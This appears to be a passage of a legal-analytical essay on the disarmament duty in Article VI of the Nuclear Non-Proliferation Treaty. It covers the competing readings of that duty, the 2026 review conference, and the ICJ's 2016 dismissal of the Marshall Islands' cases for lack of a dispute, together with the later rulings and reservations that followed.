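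Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, judges start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Drafting history is secondary and serves to confirm that meaning or settle an ambiguity. The history of Article VI strongly suggests that the parties did not promise any particular measure, but it is less helpful for determining how hard they promised to try.

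### Ford's reading and Joyner's

Christopher Ford, then the American special representative for nuclear non-proliferation, defended the narrow reading of Article VI in *Debating Disarmament* (2007). He argued that the article requires states to pursue negotiations in good faith but not to conclude them, and that the drafters had deliberately declined to go further. On this view, the Court's 1996 remarks that the article requires a result were non-binding and wrong, and the United States was in compliance.

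Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, concluded in *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011) that the nuclear-weapon states had not met their obligation under Article VI. He read the NPT as a bargain in which disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy carry equal legal weight, and accused those states of interpreting it as though non-proliferation came first. Disarmament lawyers such as John Burroughs also cite the International Court of Justice's finding that the parties must achieve disarmament as well as negotiate. Even without that finding, a state that never seriously negotiates would be in breach, because it has failed to pursue negotiations.

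| Premise in dispute | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Pursue negotiations" | An honest attempt, which may fail or find no partner | Real negotiations aimed at disarmament; for some lawyers, disarmament itself |
| Drafting history | States rejected specific measures, so judges should not restore them | Non-nuclear states obtained the article as part of the price of their own renunciation |
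| Purpose of the treaty | Chiefly to stop the spread of weapons, which also makes disarmament possible | To stop the spread of weapons and to remove those that exist |
| Promises at review conferences | Political commitments | Agreed guidance on what Article VI requires |
| International tension | Limits what good faith can demand | Gives no reason to postpone negotiations |

Ford's reading of the verb is more convincing. The drafters had a Romanian proposal to adopt specific measures but chose to require negotiations on measures instead, so they were probably not promising an outcome. Joyner's point about the bargain explains why the promise matters to non-nuclear states, but a promise can be essential to a deal and still be vaguely worded.

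The broad reading is stronger on international tension. The preamble expresses a hope for less tension, but Article VI does not make the duty to negotiate depend on it, and states usually need arms control most when they distrust each other. At a preparatory meeting for the 2026 review conference, Indonesia said on behalf of the non-aligned parties that disarmament must not be conditional on the security environment. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024) also records that Cuba said such a condition went against the spirit of Article VI, and that Ireland objected that "undiminished security", the principle that disarmament should leave no state less secure, had no basis in international law. Security conditions can still affect what a reasonable government would offer in talks, but they are a poor reason for not holding talks at all.

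Under the Vienna Convention, judges must take account of later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning. The review conference documents of 2000 and 2010 may qualify, since all parties accepted them, but they contain many practical steps, and it isn't clear that governments meant each one as an interpretation of Article VI.

The American government has since described the duty in terms that both camps could use. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, called Article VI "unambiguous" in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (Yeaw, 2026). He said that it obliges all five nuclear-weapon states to pursue negotiations in good faith, and that this obligation is neither selective nor an aspiration. He kept to the treaty's wording and did not claim that the states must reach a result. But because the United States accuses China and Russia of falling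 short of Article VI, it can hardly argue that the article is too vague to break.

### Modernising the arsenals

All five nuclear-weapon states are renewing their arsenals, and some are enlarging them. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026) lists new American missiles, submarines, bombers and warheads, a higher British ceiling on warheads, new French cruise missiles, novel Russian delivery systems and new Chinese missile silos. Rauf, a former IAEA official, severely criticises all five states, but they mostly defend these programmes rather than deny them. Yeaw said that the American programme was primarily designed to replace ageing systems. In its *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs accuses an unnamed nuclear superpower, evidently the United States, of using the same programme to seek absolute strategic advantage.

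On the narrow reading, none of this is a breach in itself. Mexico wanted negotiations on ending the manufacture of nuclear weapons, but the final article does not mention manufacture. A state can build missiles while negotiating about them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did throughout the arms control talks of the 1970s and 1980s.

On the broad reading, modernisation is evidence of bad faith, as the Marshall Islands pleaded. According to the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024) of the preparatory meeting, many states thought modernisation programmes suggested an intention to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. One state replied that modernisation was necessary in the current strategic environment and fully compatible with existing commitments.

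The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A submarine that enters service in the 2030s and is designed to last for decades suggests that its owner does not expect to give it up soon. The owner can answer that it must keep its deterrent safe until there is an agreement. A court would also have to extend the existing tests, since the examples in the Lake Lanoux award all concern behaviour during the talks. The 1969 judgment would be easier to extend, because it requires states to act in a way that keeps negotiations meaningful.

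Adding weapons is harder to justify under Article VI than replacing old ones, because the article separately requires negotiations on ending the arms race at an early date. Yeaw told the conference's plenary on 29 April that China had multiplied its arsenal severalfold in a decade and a half. If Yeaw is right and China also refused to discuss the increase, even a judge who accepted Ford's reading would have reason to examine whether China had broken its promise to negotiate.

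### The end of New START

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections. It allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to in 2021, and it expired in February 2026. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, points out that the two largest arsenals are now without agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating to limit or reduce their arsenals.

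The treaty's expiry breaks no promise on either reading, because the parties agreed to the end date and Article VI contains no duty to renew the treaty. The legal question is whether the two governments tried to replace it.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. Yeaw called the suspension unlawful. That is mainly a question under the treaty's own terms, but a judge could also ask whether Russia had broken off cooperation without justification. Russia later offered to respect the treaty's numerical limits for one more year. At the review conference, Russia and China both complained that the United States had not taken up the opportunity to negotiate a successor. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the American delegation repeatedly described the bilateral framework as no longer relevant in its current format. Yeaw's reason was that a future agreement should include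 both of America's nuclear peers, Russia and China.

A judge applying the narrow reading would probably find no breach by the United States or Russia, because each can point to an offer and Ford's reading does not oblige a state to accept the other side's format. The delay is more serious under the broad reading. Both governments had known since 2021 when the limits would lapse, and they did not agree on a successor in those five years. That looks like an abnormal delay, though a claimant would need the correspondence to show who caused it.

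Several American allies connected the expiry to Article VI without alleging a breach. In *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026), twelve states in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, including Australia, Canada, Germany and Japan, asked the conference to note the expiry with concern and to recall the duty to negotiate.

China, France and the United Kingdom were never parties to New START, so its end cannot be held against them on any reading.

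### Offers of talks and refusals

The nuclear-weapon states have made several proposals to each other, so it is hard to say that any of them simply refuses to negotiate. The United States offered talks among all five on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, and Yeaw said he was encouraged by some Russian and Chinese willingness to engage. On 21 May the British, French and American delegations jointly urged all five to take part in strategic stability talks. China proposed both a treaty on mutual no first use of nuclear weapons and early negotiations on legally binding assurances to non-nuclear states.

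China also rejected the American proposal. Its disarmament director, Sun Xiaobo, said China had no interest in it and described it as an attempt to shift responsibility from the country with the largest arsenal (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). China holds that the states with the largest arsenals must cut first to create the conditions for the others to join.

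This is the sort of refusal that the Lake Lanoux tribunal had in mind, but China has a defence because it gave a reason for rejecting the format and offered other subjects for negotiation. A single refusal would therefore probably not prove a breach. China's case would weaken if it rejected every forum in which others could raise the size of its arsenal, and weaken further if it never said how far the United States and Russia would have to cut before it joined.

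The American position has a similar weakness. The United States wants China included, China wants the United States and Russia to go first, and each could argue that the other "insists upon its own position", as the 1969 judgment put it. The test works best between two states, where a judge can compare a proposal with the reply. With several parties, each can make an offer that it expects another to decline, then cite the offer as proof of good faith.

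The content of the offers matters too, because Article VI calls for negotiations on "effective measures". Yeaw presented transparency and confidence-building as a basis for further arms control, and under the narrow reading they would probably count as a step in that direction. Supporters of the broad reading object that such measures make nuclear arsenals less dangerous without making them smaller. Many states said at the 2024 preparatory meeting that risk reduction was no substitute for disarmament. Kimball thinks the American offer is so vague, and five-sided talks so complex, that they could lead to inaction.

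By that standard, China's proposals have the same defect. A no-first-use treaty would limit when states may use nuclear weapons, and assurances to non-nuclear states would limit whom they may use them against, but neither would remove a warhead. Russia's offer did concern numbers, but it would have kept an existing ceiling for a year. So a judge who took the broad reading could accept that all these offers were sincere and still find that nobody had proposed to negotiate nuclear disarmament.

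### The commitments removed in May 2026

The strongest new evidence for the broad reading comes from the drafting of the 2026 review conference's outcome document. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about almost everything else, but according to Flatoff and Kimball, these states worked together to eliminate commitments to more specific disarmament steps. Kimball says in his editorial that the five forced the removal of any passage committing them to begin "negotiations on disarmament", or even to pursue discussions urgently.

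The final draft instead called for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions", so even talks about arms control were only a possible result of the dialogue. The United Nations account of the closing meeting confirms that earlier drafts included language on a successor to New START, no first use and moratoriums on producing fissile material, and that the final version left out or weakened it. The final version kept the references to Article VI.

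The conference's president also cut back a plan for questioning the five about their records. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, explains that earlier drafts required the five to present national reports for interactive discussion in plenary in every review cycle. The last draft limited the requirement to the next cycle, dropped the words "interactive discussion" and moved the sessions into a "private plenary".

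These deletions breach no obligation under the narrow reading, because a state can decline to make a new promise without breaking an existing one. The draft would also have been a political document even if the conference had adopted it. The United States could add that it had asked the conference to call on nuclear-weapon states to join multilateral talks and was prepared to accept the final text.

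That defence is sound for most of the deleted passages, because Article VI does not require any state to adopt a no-first-use policy or halt fissile material production. It is much weaker for the commitment to begin negotiations on disarmament, because the five already have a duty to pursue them. They may have objected to a particular timetable or forum. But if they objected to the commitment itself, a court could reasonably take that as evidence of how they regard the duty.

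Proving a breach would be difficult. The conference negotiated the text in closed sessions, and the UN account, which is not an official record, lists what was removed but not who asked for each change. Kimball leads an organisation that campaigns for arms control, and his article with Libby Flatoff relies partly on diplomats who spoke anonymously. Rauf is more specific about Russia. He writes that its demands included replacing "total elimination" of nuclear arsenals with "ultimate and complete elimination" and removing language that recognised the norm against nuclear testing. A claimant would need the delegations' written amendments to confirm such accounts and to establish what the other four had asked for.

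The official record shows that non-nuclear states had complained of the same practice before. At the close of the 2024 preparatory meeting, Egypt's delegate described a familiar pattern in which the nuclear-weapon states put intense pressure on a draft reflecting the majority's views, and the draft returned with weaker disarmament commitments. Repeated conduct of this kind is stronger evidence of bad faith than a single month of negotiations in New York, because good faith concerns a state's attitude over time.

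A claimant relying on the broad reading would therefore need to combine several facts: no disarmament negotiations are under way, New START has no replacement, arsenals are expanding, and there has been a joint effort to avoid saying that negotiations should begin. Under Ford's reading, a judge would have to ask whether each state had refused a genuine chance to negotiate, and on the public record all five could probably point to something they had offered. Even on the broad reading, the evidence differs from state to state. The United States and Russia would have to answer for the failure to replace New START, and China for the growth of its arsenal and its rejection of the American talks. A claimant would have little against France and the United Kingdom beyond modernisation and the deleted commitments.

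## When a disagreement becomes a dispute a court can hear

No court has weighed evidence of this kind against a nuclear-weapon state. The Marshall Islands asked the ICJ to do so in 2014, and in October 2016 the Court dismissed its three cases without interpreting Article VI. The Court held that the Marshall Islands had no legal dispute with any of the three states when it filed its claims.

The Court's Statute allows it to decide only disputes that states submit to it. Governments usually meet this condition without trying, because they exchange letters of protest for years before either goes to court. The Marshall Islands had sent no such letters, but it had criticised the nuclear powers as a group at international conferences. The Court had to decide whether that criticism amounted to a dispute with any one of them.

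### Nine applications

The United States governed the Marshall Islands for most of the years in which it tested nuclear weapons there. The UN Security Council had placed the islands under American administration as a trust territory in April 1947, and it ended the trusteeship in December 1990. The Marshall Islands joined the UN on 17 September 1991 and the NPT in January 1995. The International Court of Justice accepted that this history gave the Marshall Islands special reasons for concern about nuclear disarmament, but said the country still had to show that the Court had jurisdiction.

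The Marshall Islands deposited its optional clause declaration on 24 April 2013 and filed its nine applications exactly a year later. The interval mattered, because the British declaration excluded cases by states that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months earlier. Only the cases against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan went onto the Court's list, since China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States had no usable declarations and did not consent. (It also sued the United States in an American federal court on the same day.)

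The application against the United Kingdom (International Court of Justice, 2014) has separate sections on British plans to modernise the arsenal and on British opposition to negotiating a nuclear weapons convention. It makes six claims. Four of them cover two complaints, each made once under the NPT and once under customary law. The first complaint is that the United Kingdom failed to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion, and the second is that it was improving its arsenal and keeping it indefinitely while failing to negotiate an end to the arms race. The fifth claim is that, through this conduct, the United Kingdom also failed to perform its obligations in good faith. The sixth is that it effectively prevented most non-nuclear states from fulfilling their own part of Article VI.

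The Marshall Islands asked the Court to declare these breaches and to order the United Kingdom to take all steps necessary to comply within one year, including pursuing negotiations on a disarmament convention and starting them if necessary. The claims relied on the 1996 opinion's demanding language about concluding negotiations, but the order would mainly have required conduct that a single government can carry out. It would not have required the United Kingdom to disarm or to produce a treaty within the year.

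The cases against India and Pakistan rested on customary law alone, since neither state is a party to the NPT. India said in June 2014 that the Court had no jurisdiction, and the Court decided to settle that question first.

Two people from the 1996 proceedings took part again. John Burroughs, who defends the broad reading of the advisory opinion, was one of the Marshall Islands' counsel. Mohammed Bedjaoui, who had presided over the Court in 1996, returned as a judge ad hoc. A state may choose such a judge for a single case if none of the permanent judges is its national.

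### The five British objections

The United Kingdom filed its preliminary objections in June 2015. Bhandari, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari*, sets out all five.

The United Kingdom first objected that no "justiciable dispute" existed when the Marshall Islands filed its application, because the Marshall Islands had never told it about the claim. Its second objection relied on the Marshall Islands' own declaration, which covered only disputes about situations or facts after 17 September 1991. The British government argued that any dispute would have to concern continuous conduct since the NPT entered into force in 1970, so the entire claim fell outside the declaration.

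The third objection was based on the British declaration, which excluded any state that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for the purpose of the dispute. The United Kingdom said that the Marshall Islands had done this. The fourth objection was that the case affected the essential interests of states that were not taking part, and the fifth was that a judgment would have no practical consequence.

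The second and third objections depended on the wording of two optional clause declarations and would not arise if the NPT had a compromissory clause. The first and fourth could arise no matter how a case reached the Court.

### What the respondent has to know

The predecessor of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) defined a dispute in 1924 as a disagreement between two parties about the law or the facts, or a clash between their legal positions or interests. In 1962 the ICJ added that one side must "positively" oppose the other's claim. It repeated both definitions in 2016 and stressed that they involve few formalities. Under the optional clause, a state need not negotiate first, send a formal protest or announce that it intends to sue, unless one of the states' declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction requires it.

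The United Kingdom had relied on Article 43 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a restatement of the law by the UN's International Law Commission. Article 43 requires an injured state to give notice of its claim to the state it holds responsible. The Court replied that, according to the Commission's commentary, the articles do not deal with the jurisdiction of courts.

But the Court then applied a test that seems to reintroduce a notice requirement in another form. The evidence must show that the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware", that the applicant positively opposed its views. In principle, this must be true on the day the case is filed.

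The Court reasoned that letting statements made during the proceedings create the dispute would be unfair to the respondent, which would have no chance to react to a complaint about its conduct before the case began. It would also undermine the rule that the dispute must exist before the case begins. Such statements could still confirm that a dispute existed or clarify what it was about.

### How the Court treated the evidence

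The Marshall Islands accepted that it had never raised the matter directly with the United Kingdom, so it relied on four other kinds of evidence of a dispute. The Court observed that the Marshall Islands had had opportunities to raise the matter, since senior British officials had visited the islands before the case.

The Marshall Islands first cited its own statements at international meetings as evidence of a dispute. In September 2013, at a General Assembly meeting on nuclear disarmament in New York, its foreign minister urged all nuclear weapons states to "intensify efforts to address their responsibilities". The International Court of Justice considered this an exhortation, because the minister had not mentioned the duty to negotiate or accused anyone of breaking it, and a call to intensify efforts implied that the nuclear powers were already making some.

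The second statement was stronger. At a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, the Marshall Islands said on 13 February 2014 that states with nuclear arsenals were "failing to fulfil their legal obligations" to negotiate. The Court still found this insufficient to establish a dispute. The United Kingdom had not attended, the conference was not about disarmament negotiations, and the statement did not say what the United Kingdom in particular had done wrong. The Court thought such detail especially necessary because the Marshall Islands was complaining about conduct that had not changed for many years. Such a general statement did not call for a British reply, so the Court could not infer a dispute from the lack of one.

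The Marshall Islands also argued that its application could itself serve as notice of its claim. The Court answered that an application cannot create a dispute that does not already exist. In 1996 it had found a dispute between Bosnia and Yugoslavia without citing earlier exchanges, but it now explained that the two had been in an armed conflict and that their prior conduct was enough to show a dispute.

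The third kind of evidence was voting. In December 2013 the General Assembly adopted resolution 68/32 by 137 votes to 28, with 20 abstentions. It called for urgent compliance with legal obligations on nuclear disarmament and for negotiations on a comprehensive convention. The Marshall Islands voted for the resolution and the United Kingdom voted against it. The Court said that votes can be evidence of a dispute, particularly when governments explain them, but that a vote on a resolution containing many propositions does not show a state's position on each one.

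Finally, the Marshall Islands pointed to British conduct. The United Kingdom had declined to join disarmament initiatives, had started no negotiations and was replacing its nuclear weapons. Its ministers had told Parliament in 2006 and 2010 that renewing the deterrent was consistent with the NPT. The Court agreed that a respondent's conduct can help show that the parties hold opposing views. But the Marshall Islands had not specified what it objected to in British conduct before it sued, so the Court found that this conduct did not show opposition to a claim.

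India attended the Nayarit conference, as the International Court of Justice acknowledged, but the Court reached the same conclusion in the Indian case as in the British one. The main defect was therefore the lack of particulars, and Britain's absence from the conference was only an additional one.

### The votes

In each case, the International Court of Justice voted first on the objection that no dispute existed and then on whether the case could proceed. The vote counts for Pakistan, which the Court announced on the same day, match those for India.

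| Respondent | Law behind the claim | No dispute existed | The case cannot proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | NPT and customary law | 8 to 8, with the President's casting vote | 9 to 7 |
| India | Customary law | 9 to 7 | 10 to 6 |
| Pakistan | Customary law | 9 to 7 | 10 to 6 |

President Ronny Abraham of France had the casting vote. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judges' opinions, he had expressed reservations about the test when the Court developed it in earlier cases, but now considered himself bound by those decisions.

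The eight judges who upheld the British objection included the nationals of all five NPT nuclear-weapon states and of India. This is weak evidence of bias, because judges from the same five states all voted in 1996 to find that the duty to negotiate disarmament exists.

The vote of Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf of Somalia accounts for the difference between the votes in the British and Indian cases. He rejected the awareness test in both, but thought India had no dispute with the Marshall Islands under any test because it had consistently voted for resolutions calling for negotiations on a disarmament treaty. The United Kingdom had opposed such negotiations and favoured a step-by-step approach. On this reasoning, a state can avoid a dispute by voting for disarmament negotiations every year while it upgrades its arsenal. The Marshall Islands had also complained about India's upgrading, but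 Yusuf defined the disagreement as being about whether to begin and conclude negotiations.

In the British case, Judge Peter Tomka of Slovakia found that a dispute existed, so he voted against the objection. But he also voted with the majority that the case could not proceed, because he thought the Court could not fairly examine British conduct without hearing from the other nuclear powers. Nine judges therefore voted to end the case, but only eight did so for the reason the Court gave.

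### Fairness to the respondent

The Australian judge James Crawford made the most thorough criticism of the awareness test in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Crawford*. He pointed out that neither the Court nor its predecessor had previously rejected an entire case because no dispute existed on the day of filing. Three times they had refused to hear part of a case for lack of a dispute. Each time, the two governments had discussed a closely related matter without mentioning the claim that the court refused to hear, which suggested that they did not disagree about it.

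The Court relied on its 2011 judgment in Georgia's case against Russia and its 2016 judgment in Nicaragua's case against Colombia. Crawford answered that those judgments had mentioned a respondent's awareness only as a fact, not as a legal requirement. The judgment in Nicaragua's case came out on 17 March 2016, the day after the hearings in the British case ended, so the Marshall Islands could not discuss it in oral argument.

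Judge Hisashi Owada of Japan defended the majority on this point, describing awareness as the common element in all the earlier cases and as what turns a mere disagreement into a legal dispute. He may be right that the cases share this element, but that does not make it a requirement. Most successful claimants have probably also sent letters, which the Court does not require.

In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Yusuf*, Yusuf objects that the Court cannot investigate the "consciousness, perception and other mental processes" of states. He also asks how a respondent could become aware of a complaint "if not through notification or some sort of notice", although the Court had said notice was unnecessary. The second objection is harder to answer than the first, which the majority's wording partly meets because a judge can infer from public documents that a government could not have been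 unaware of something.

Crawford also thought the majority had looked for the wrong kind of dispute. He relied on the Court's 1962 judgment in the cases that Ethiopia and Liberia brought against South Africa over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia. The Court held that states need not go through the "formality and pretence" of separate talks with an opponent if they have argued with it collectively in an international organisation. Crawford concluded that a disagreement among many states can develop into a set of disputes between pairs of them.

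In Crawford's view, two groups of states had been arguing about Article VI for years, and everyone knew it. He cited the New Agenda Coalition, whose members include Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, and which had condemned the nuclear-weapon states' failure to pursue and conclude negotiations. The Marshall Islands had gradually joined that side by the time of the Nayarit conference. Its statement there applied to the United Kingdom because the British government openly acknowledges having nuclear weapons, and Crawford saw no need for more detail at this stage.

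His account of the broader disagreement is convincing, but his evidence about the Marshall Islands is weaker. He quoted its speech at the 2010 review conference, which the United Kingdom attended. In that speech, the Marshall Islands condemned "a small few" who seemed determined to break the rules, particularly by "testing or assembling" nuclear weapons. That description seems to fit North Korea or Iran better than the United Kingdom. The Marshall Islands then urged nuclear-weapon states to intensify their efforts, much as it did in the 2013 statement that the Court had dismissed. Tomka, who also found a dispute, conceded that the Marshall Islands had not been particularly active on disarmament for some time. The case for a dispute therefore depends mostly on a few sentences the Marshall Islands delivered at Nayarit ten weeks before it sued.

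The judges also disagreed about whom the dispute requirement protects. Crawford and Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade of Brazil thought it protects the Court by ensuring there is something to decide. Patrick Robinson of Jamaica regarded the respondent's chance to react as a question of fair procedure, separate from whether a dispute exists. The United Kingdom had almost fourteen months to react between the application and its objections, and it used them to oppose the case.

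The majority was thinking of a government's chance to change course or settle before a case begins. That chance matters when the government might not know that another objects to its conduct. It mattered less here, because British policy had been the same for decades and ministers had already defended its legality in Parliament. British counsel also conceded at the hearing that urgent or severe conduct, such as an imminent execution, could sometimes create a dispute without written notice.

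Tomka noted that a state warned of a coming claim can withdraw its acceptance of jurisdiction before the claimant files. Claimants under the optional clause therefore have good reason to give no warning, but staying silent puts them at a disadvantage under the awareness test.

The majority was right about the New York statement, in which the Marshall Islands accused no one. The majority's treatment of the Nayarit statement is less persuasive. There, the Marshall Islands named a legal duty and said that every state with nuclear weapons was failing to perform it. Only nine states had nuclear weapons, and the alleged breach was a failure to act, so details about Britain's conduct would have added little to what the British government already knew.

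### Whether a diplomatic note would have been enough

Several judges on both sides of the vote thought the defect was easy to repair. Judge Dalveer Bhandari of India, who voted to dismiss, wrote that the Marshall Islands could cure the lack of awareness by giving proper notice and then bring the case again. He considered a second case undesirable and wanted the Court to decide the other objections too. Bedjaoui, who voted the other way, said a note with a few lines opposing British nuclear policy would be enough. Owada suggested that a new application might not meet the same objection, though he left open whether it would survive the others.

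In dissent, Yusuf and Robinson thought it wasteful to dismiss a case that the applicant could immediately refile. Since the 1920s, the Court and its predecessor had often overlooked defects that a claimant could cure by refiling. In 2008, for example, the Court let Croatia's case against Serbia proceed although Serbia had not had access to the Court when Croatia filed. The majority did not apply that flexibility to the requirement that a dispute exist.

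If the Marshall Islands had sent a note before April 2014 that named the United Kingdom, identified the conduct and cited Article VI, it would very probably have defeated the first objection. The note would have had to leave the British government time to respond. The Court set no minimum period, but its concern that a state have the chance to react suggests that a note delivered just before filing would have been risky.

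After the judgment, a note was a less reliable remedy because the United Kingdom could have invoked a new reservation against a second application. It had amended its declaration at the end of 2014, while the case was pending, to exclude claims substantially the same as one already submitted to the Court. The Marshall Islands did not file a second application, and less than five months after the judgment the British government closed this route almost completely.

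### Judging states that are not before the court

A claimant whose note had been enough to establish a dispute would still have faced the other four objections. Judge Giorgio Gaja of Italy, who voted with the majority, said the court would have done better to examine other objections that were likely to come up again, since disputes had clearly arisen by the time of the judgment.

Crawford called the objection about absent states perhaps the most plausible of the remaining four. It comes from the Monetary Gold case of 1954. German forces had taken gold belonging to Albania's national bank from Rome in 1943, and after the war Italy claimed it as compensation for a wrong it said Albania had committed. Italy brought the case against France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which were responsible for distributing the gold. To decide whether Italy should have it, the Court would first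 have had to rule whether Albania had broken the law. Albania was not a party to the case and had not consented, so the Court refused to decide.

According to Crawford, later cases have kept this rule narrow, applying it only where the ICJ must determine an absent state's legal position before it can decide the claim. The Court can still hear a case if its ruling would only imply something about that state, because its judgments bind only the parties. In 1992 it agreed to hear Nauru's claim against Australia over land damaged by phosphate mining, although the United Kingdom and New Zealand had shared responsibility for administering the island. In 1995 it refused to hear Portugal's claim against Australia over East Timor, because it would have had to rule on Indonesia's conduct there.

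Bhandari thought the rule was probably decisive in the Marshall Islands' cases. By the applicant's own figures, the three states before the Court held less than 3% of the world's nuclear weapons, and he considered the participation of the other nuclear-armed states indispensable. But the size of an absent state's arsenal does not determine whether the rule applies. A judge can find that the United Kingdom refused an invitation to negotiate without deciding whether Russia, which has far more weapons, acted lawfully.

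Crawford preferred to leave the matter until the Court had heard the merits, because much depends on what Article VI requires. He accepted that the Court cannot order absent states to negotiate and that no state can negotiate alone. But a state can break a duty to negotiate by its own conduct, and the Court can rule that it has done so.

His approach makes some of the six claims against the United Kingdom easier to try than others. The Court could judge whether the United Kingdom had blocked other states' initiatives, and examine its refusals to take part in talks, without ruling on any other state. The claim that it had failed to bring negotiations to a conclusion is much harder to separate from other states' conduct, because all the nuclear powers share that failure and a judge would have to decide how much of it was due to each. Relying on the 1996 opinion's "precise result" therefore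 gives a claimant a stronger duty to invoke, but makes it harder to try one state alone for breaching it.

Tomka's reason for ending the case was broader than the Monetary Gold rule, which he expressly said he was not applying. He argued that one nuclear power's willingness to disarm depends on that of the others, so the Court could not stand on "safe ground" if it considered the United Kingdom alone. This is a strong argument about evidence, because whether a refusal to negotiate was reasonable may well depend on what Russia or the United States had offered, possibly in private.

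Tomka's argument is less convincing as a reason to reject the entire claim. Courts regularly decide cases on incomplete evidence, and the United Kingdom could have produced its own correspondence with the other nuclear powers. His approach would also mean that as long as one nuclear-weapon state stayed outside the Court's jurisdiction, nobody could sue the others. Tomka himself regretted this and said the obstacle would disappear if every UN member were subject to the Court's compulsory jurisdiction.

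### Later rulings on the awareness test

The International Court of Justice returned to the test in 2022, in The Gambia's case against Myanmar over Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Court's press release, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2022), records that The Gambia filed its application in November 2019 and that the Court found jurisdiction under Article IX of the Genocide Convention.

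Myanmar made an argument much like the British one. The Gambia had referred to the Rohingya in General Assembly debates in 2018 and 2019 and had sent Myanmar a diplomatic note in 2019. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Myanmar replied that these statements did not set out specific legal claims. Myanmar also argued that both sides had to be aware of their opposing positions, and that it had never rejected any specific claim.

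The Court unanimously found that a dispute existed. As Fietta explains, it held that a respondent need not expressly oppose the claim, because in some circumstances the Court can infer rejection from silence. Otherwise a government could avoid being sued by not responding to the claim. The Court still asked whether Myanmar knew of The Gambia's opposition, and found that it did, from the diplomatic note and from reports by a UN fact-finding mission in 2018 and 2019. The Court therefore kept the awareness test but made it easier for a claimant to satisfy.

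Myanmar also objected that The Gambia was really acting for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim states. The International Court of Justice's *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022) states that support from such an organisation does not prevent a state from being the applicant. That would help a small non-nuclear state that needed a larger group's money and lawyers to bring a claim.

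Genocide cases have continued to meet the test for a dispute. In January 2024, the Court found provisionally that a dispute existed between South Africa and Israel under the Genocide Convention, citing South Africa's public accusations and Israel's public denials. A week later, it rejected Russia's argument that it had no dispute with Ukraine under the same convention.

These rulings would give a claimant under Article VI only limited help. They concerned accusations of genocide, to which a government could be expected to respond, and two of them arose during wars. In the Myanmar case, UN investigators had documented the conduct thoroughly, so The Gambia did not have to supply all the details itself. Nobody has a mandate to investigate compliance with Article VI, so a claimant would have to compile its own account of what each nuclear-weapon state had done.

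Some of the statements at the 2026 NPT review conference might already come closer to meeting the standard than the statement at Nayarit did. Iran accused the United States, the United Kingdom and France by name, at a conference on the treaty itself that all three attended. If Iran also said which acts it meant, those governments could hardly claim to be unaware of the complaint. Even if a dispute existed, Iran would still need their consent to the Court's jurisdiction.

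### The declarations rewritten

After its victory, the British government made a second case much harder by changing its optional clause declaration. The new declaration is dated 22 February 2017, according to a notice in the United Nations Treaty Collection. BASIC quotes the government's explanation that the changes drew on the arguments behind its preliminary objections.

The United Kingdom's declaration now excludes a dispute on any subject unless the claimant has given the United Kingdom at least six months' notice that it intends to go to court if they cannot reach a settlement (UK government, 2017). The Court had found no duty of notice in general international law, but it had said that a declaration may impose one.

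The British government also added the nuclear reservation, which keeps disputes about nuclear weapons and disarmament out of the International Court of Justice unless all five NPT nuclear-weapon states take part. In its written statement on the Court, the government said that British actions in this area could not "meaningfully be judged in isolation", which is similar to Tomka's reasoning.

The British reservation goes well beyond the Monetary Gold rule, which would stop only claims that require a ruling on an absent state. The reservation excludes anything "connected with or related to" nuclear weapons. BASIC points out that this would cover a case about the United Kingdom using them, even against a state that had none. Such a claim might raise no question about the conduct of China or France.

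Pakistan also replaced its declaration in March 2017, and India did so in September 2019. Neither new declaration singles out disarmament, but both contain national security reservations that either government could invoke if another state sued it over its nuclear arsenal. All three respondents of 2014 therefore have defences they did not have then.

The British notice period also confirms Tomka's warning. The declaration published by the International Court of Justice lets the British government add or change reservations at any time, with immediate effect. When a state gives the required notice, on nuclear weapons or any other subject, the United Kingdom therefore has six months to withdraw its consent.

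## To whom the promise is owed and what they may do if it is broken

The judges who dismissed the Marshall Islands' cases in 2016 did not decide whether the country was entitled to complain about a breach of Article VI. A treaty can bind a government without giving every other party the right to sue over a breach or to stop performing in return. Both rights depend on how the parties owe their duties to each other.

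The International Law Commission (2007) distinguishes three structures of obligation in the commentary to its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. In the first, a state owes a duty to one other state at a time, even under a treaty with nearly two hundred parties. For example, every government must protect the foreign embassies on its soil, but it owes the protection of the Danish embassy to Denmark. If its police let a mob into that embassy, Denmark is the injured state.

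Other duties are interdependent, meaning each party's performance depends on everyone else's. The Commission's example is a disarmament treaty. No government would scrap its weapons if it knew a rival was secretly keeping its own, so a serious breach by one party undermines the treaty for all. Every party then counts as injured, even if none can show damage.

A state may also owe a duty to all the parties to a treaty because the treaty protects something they all value. Lawyers call this an obligation *erga omnes partes*. When a party to the Convention against Torture shelters a torturer, the other parties suffer no loss for which they could claim compensation, but each has an interest in seeing him tried.

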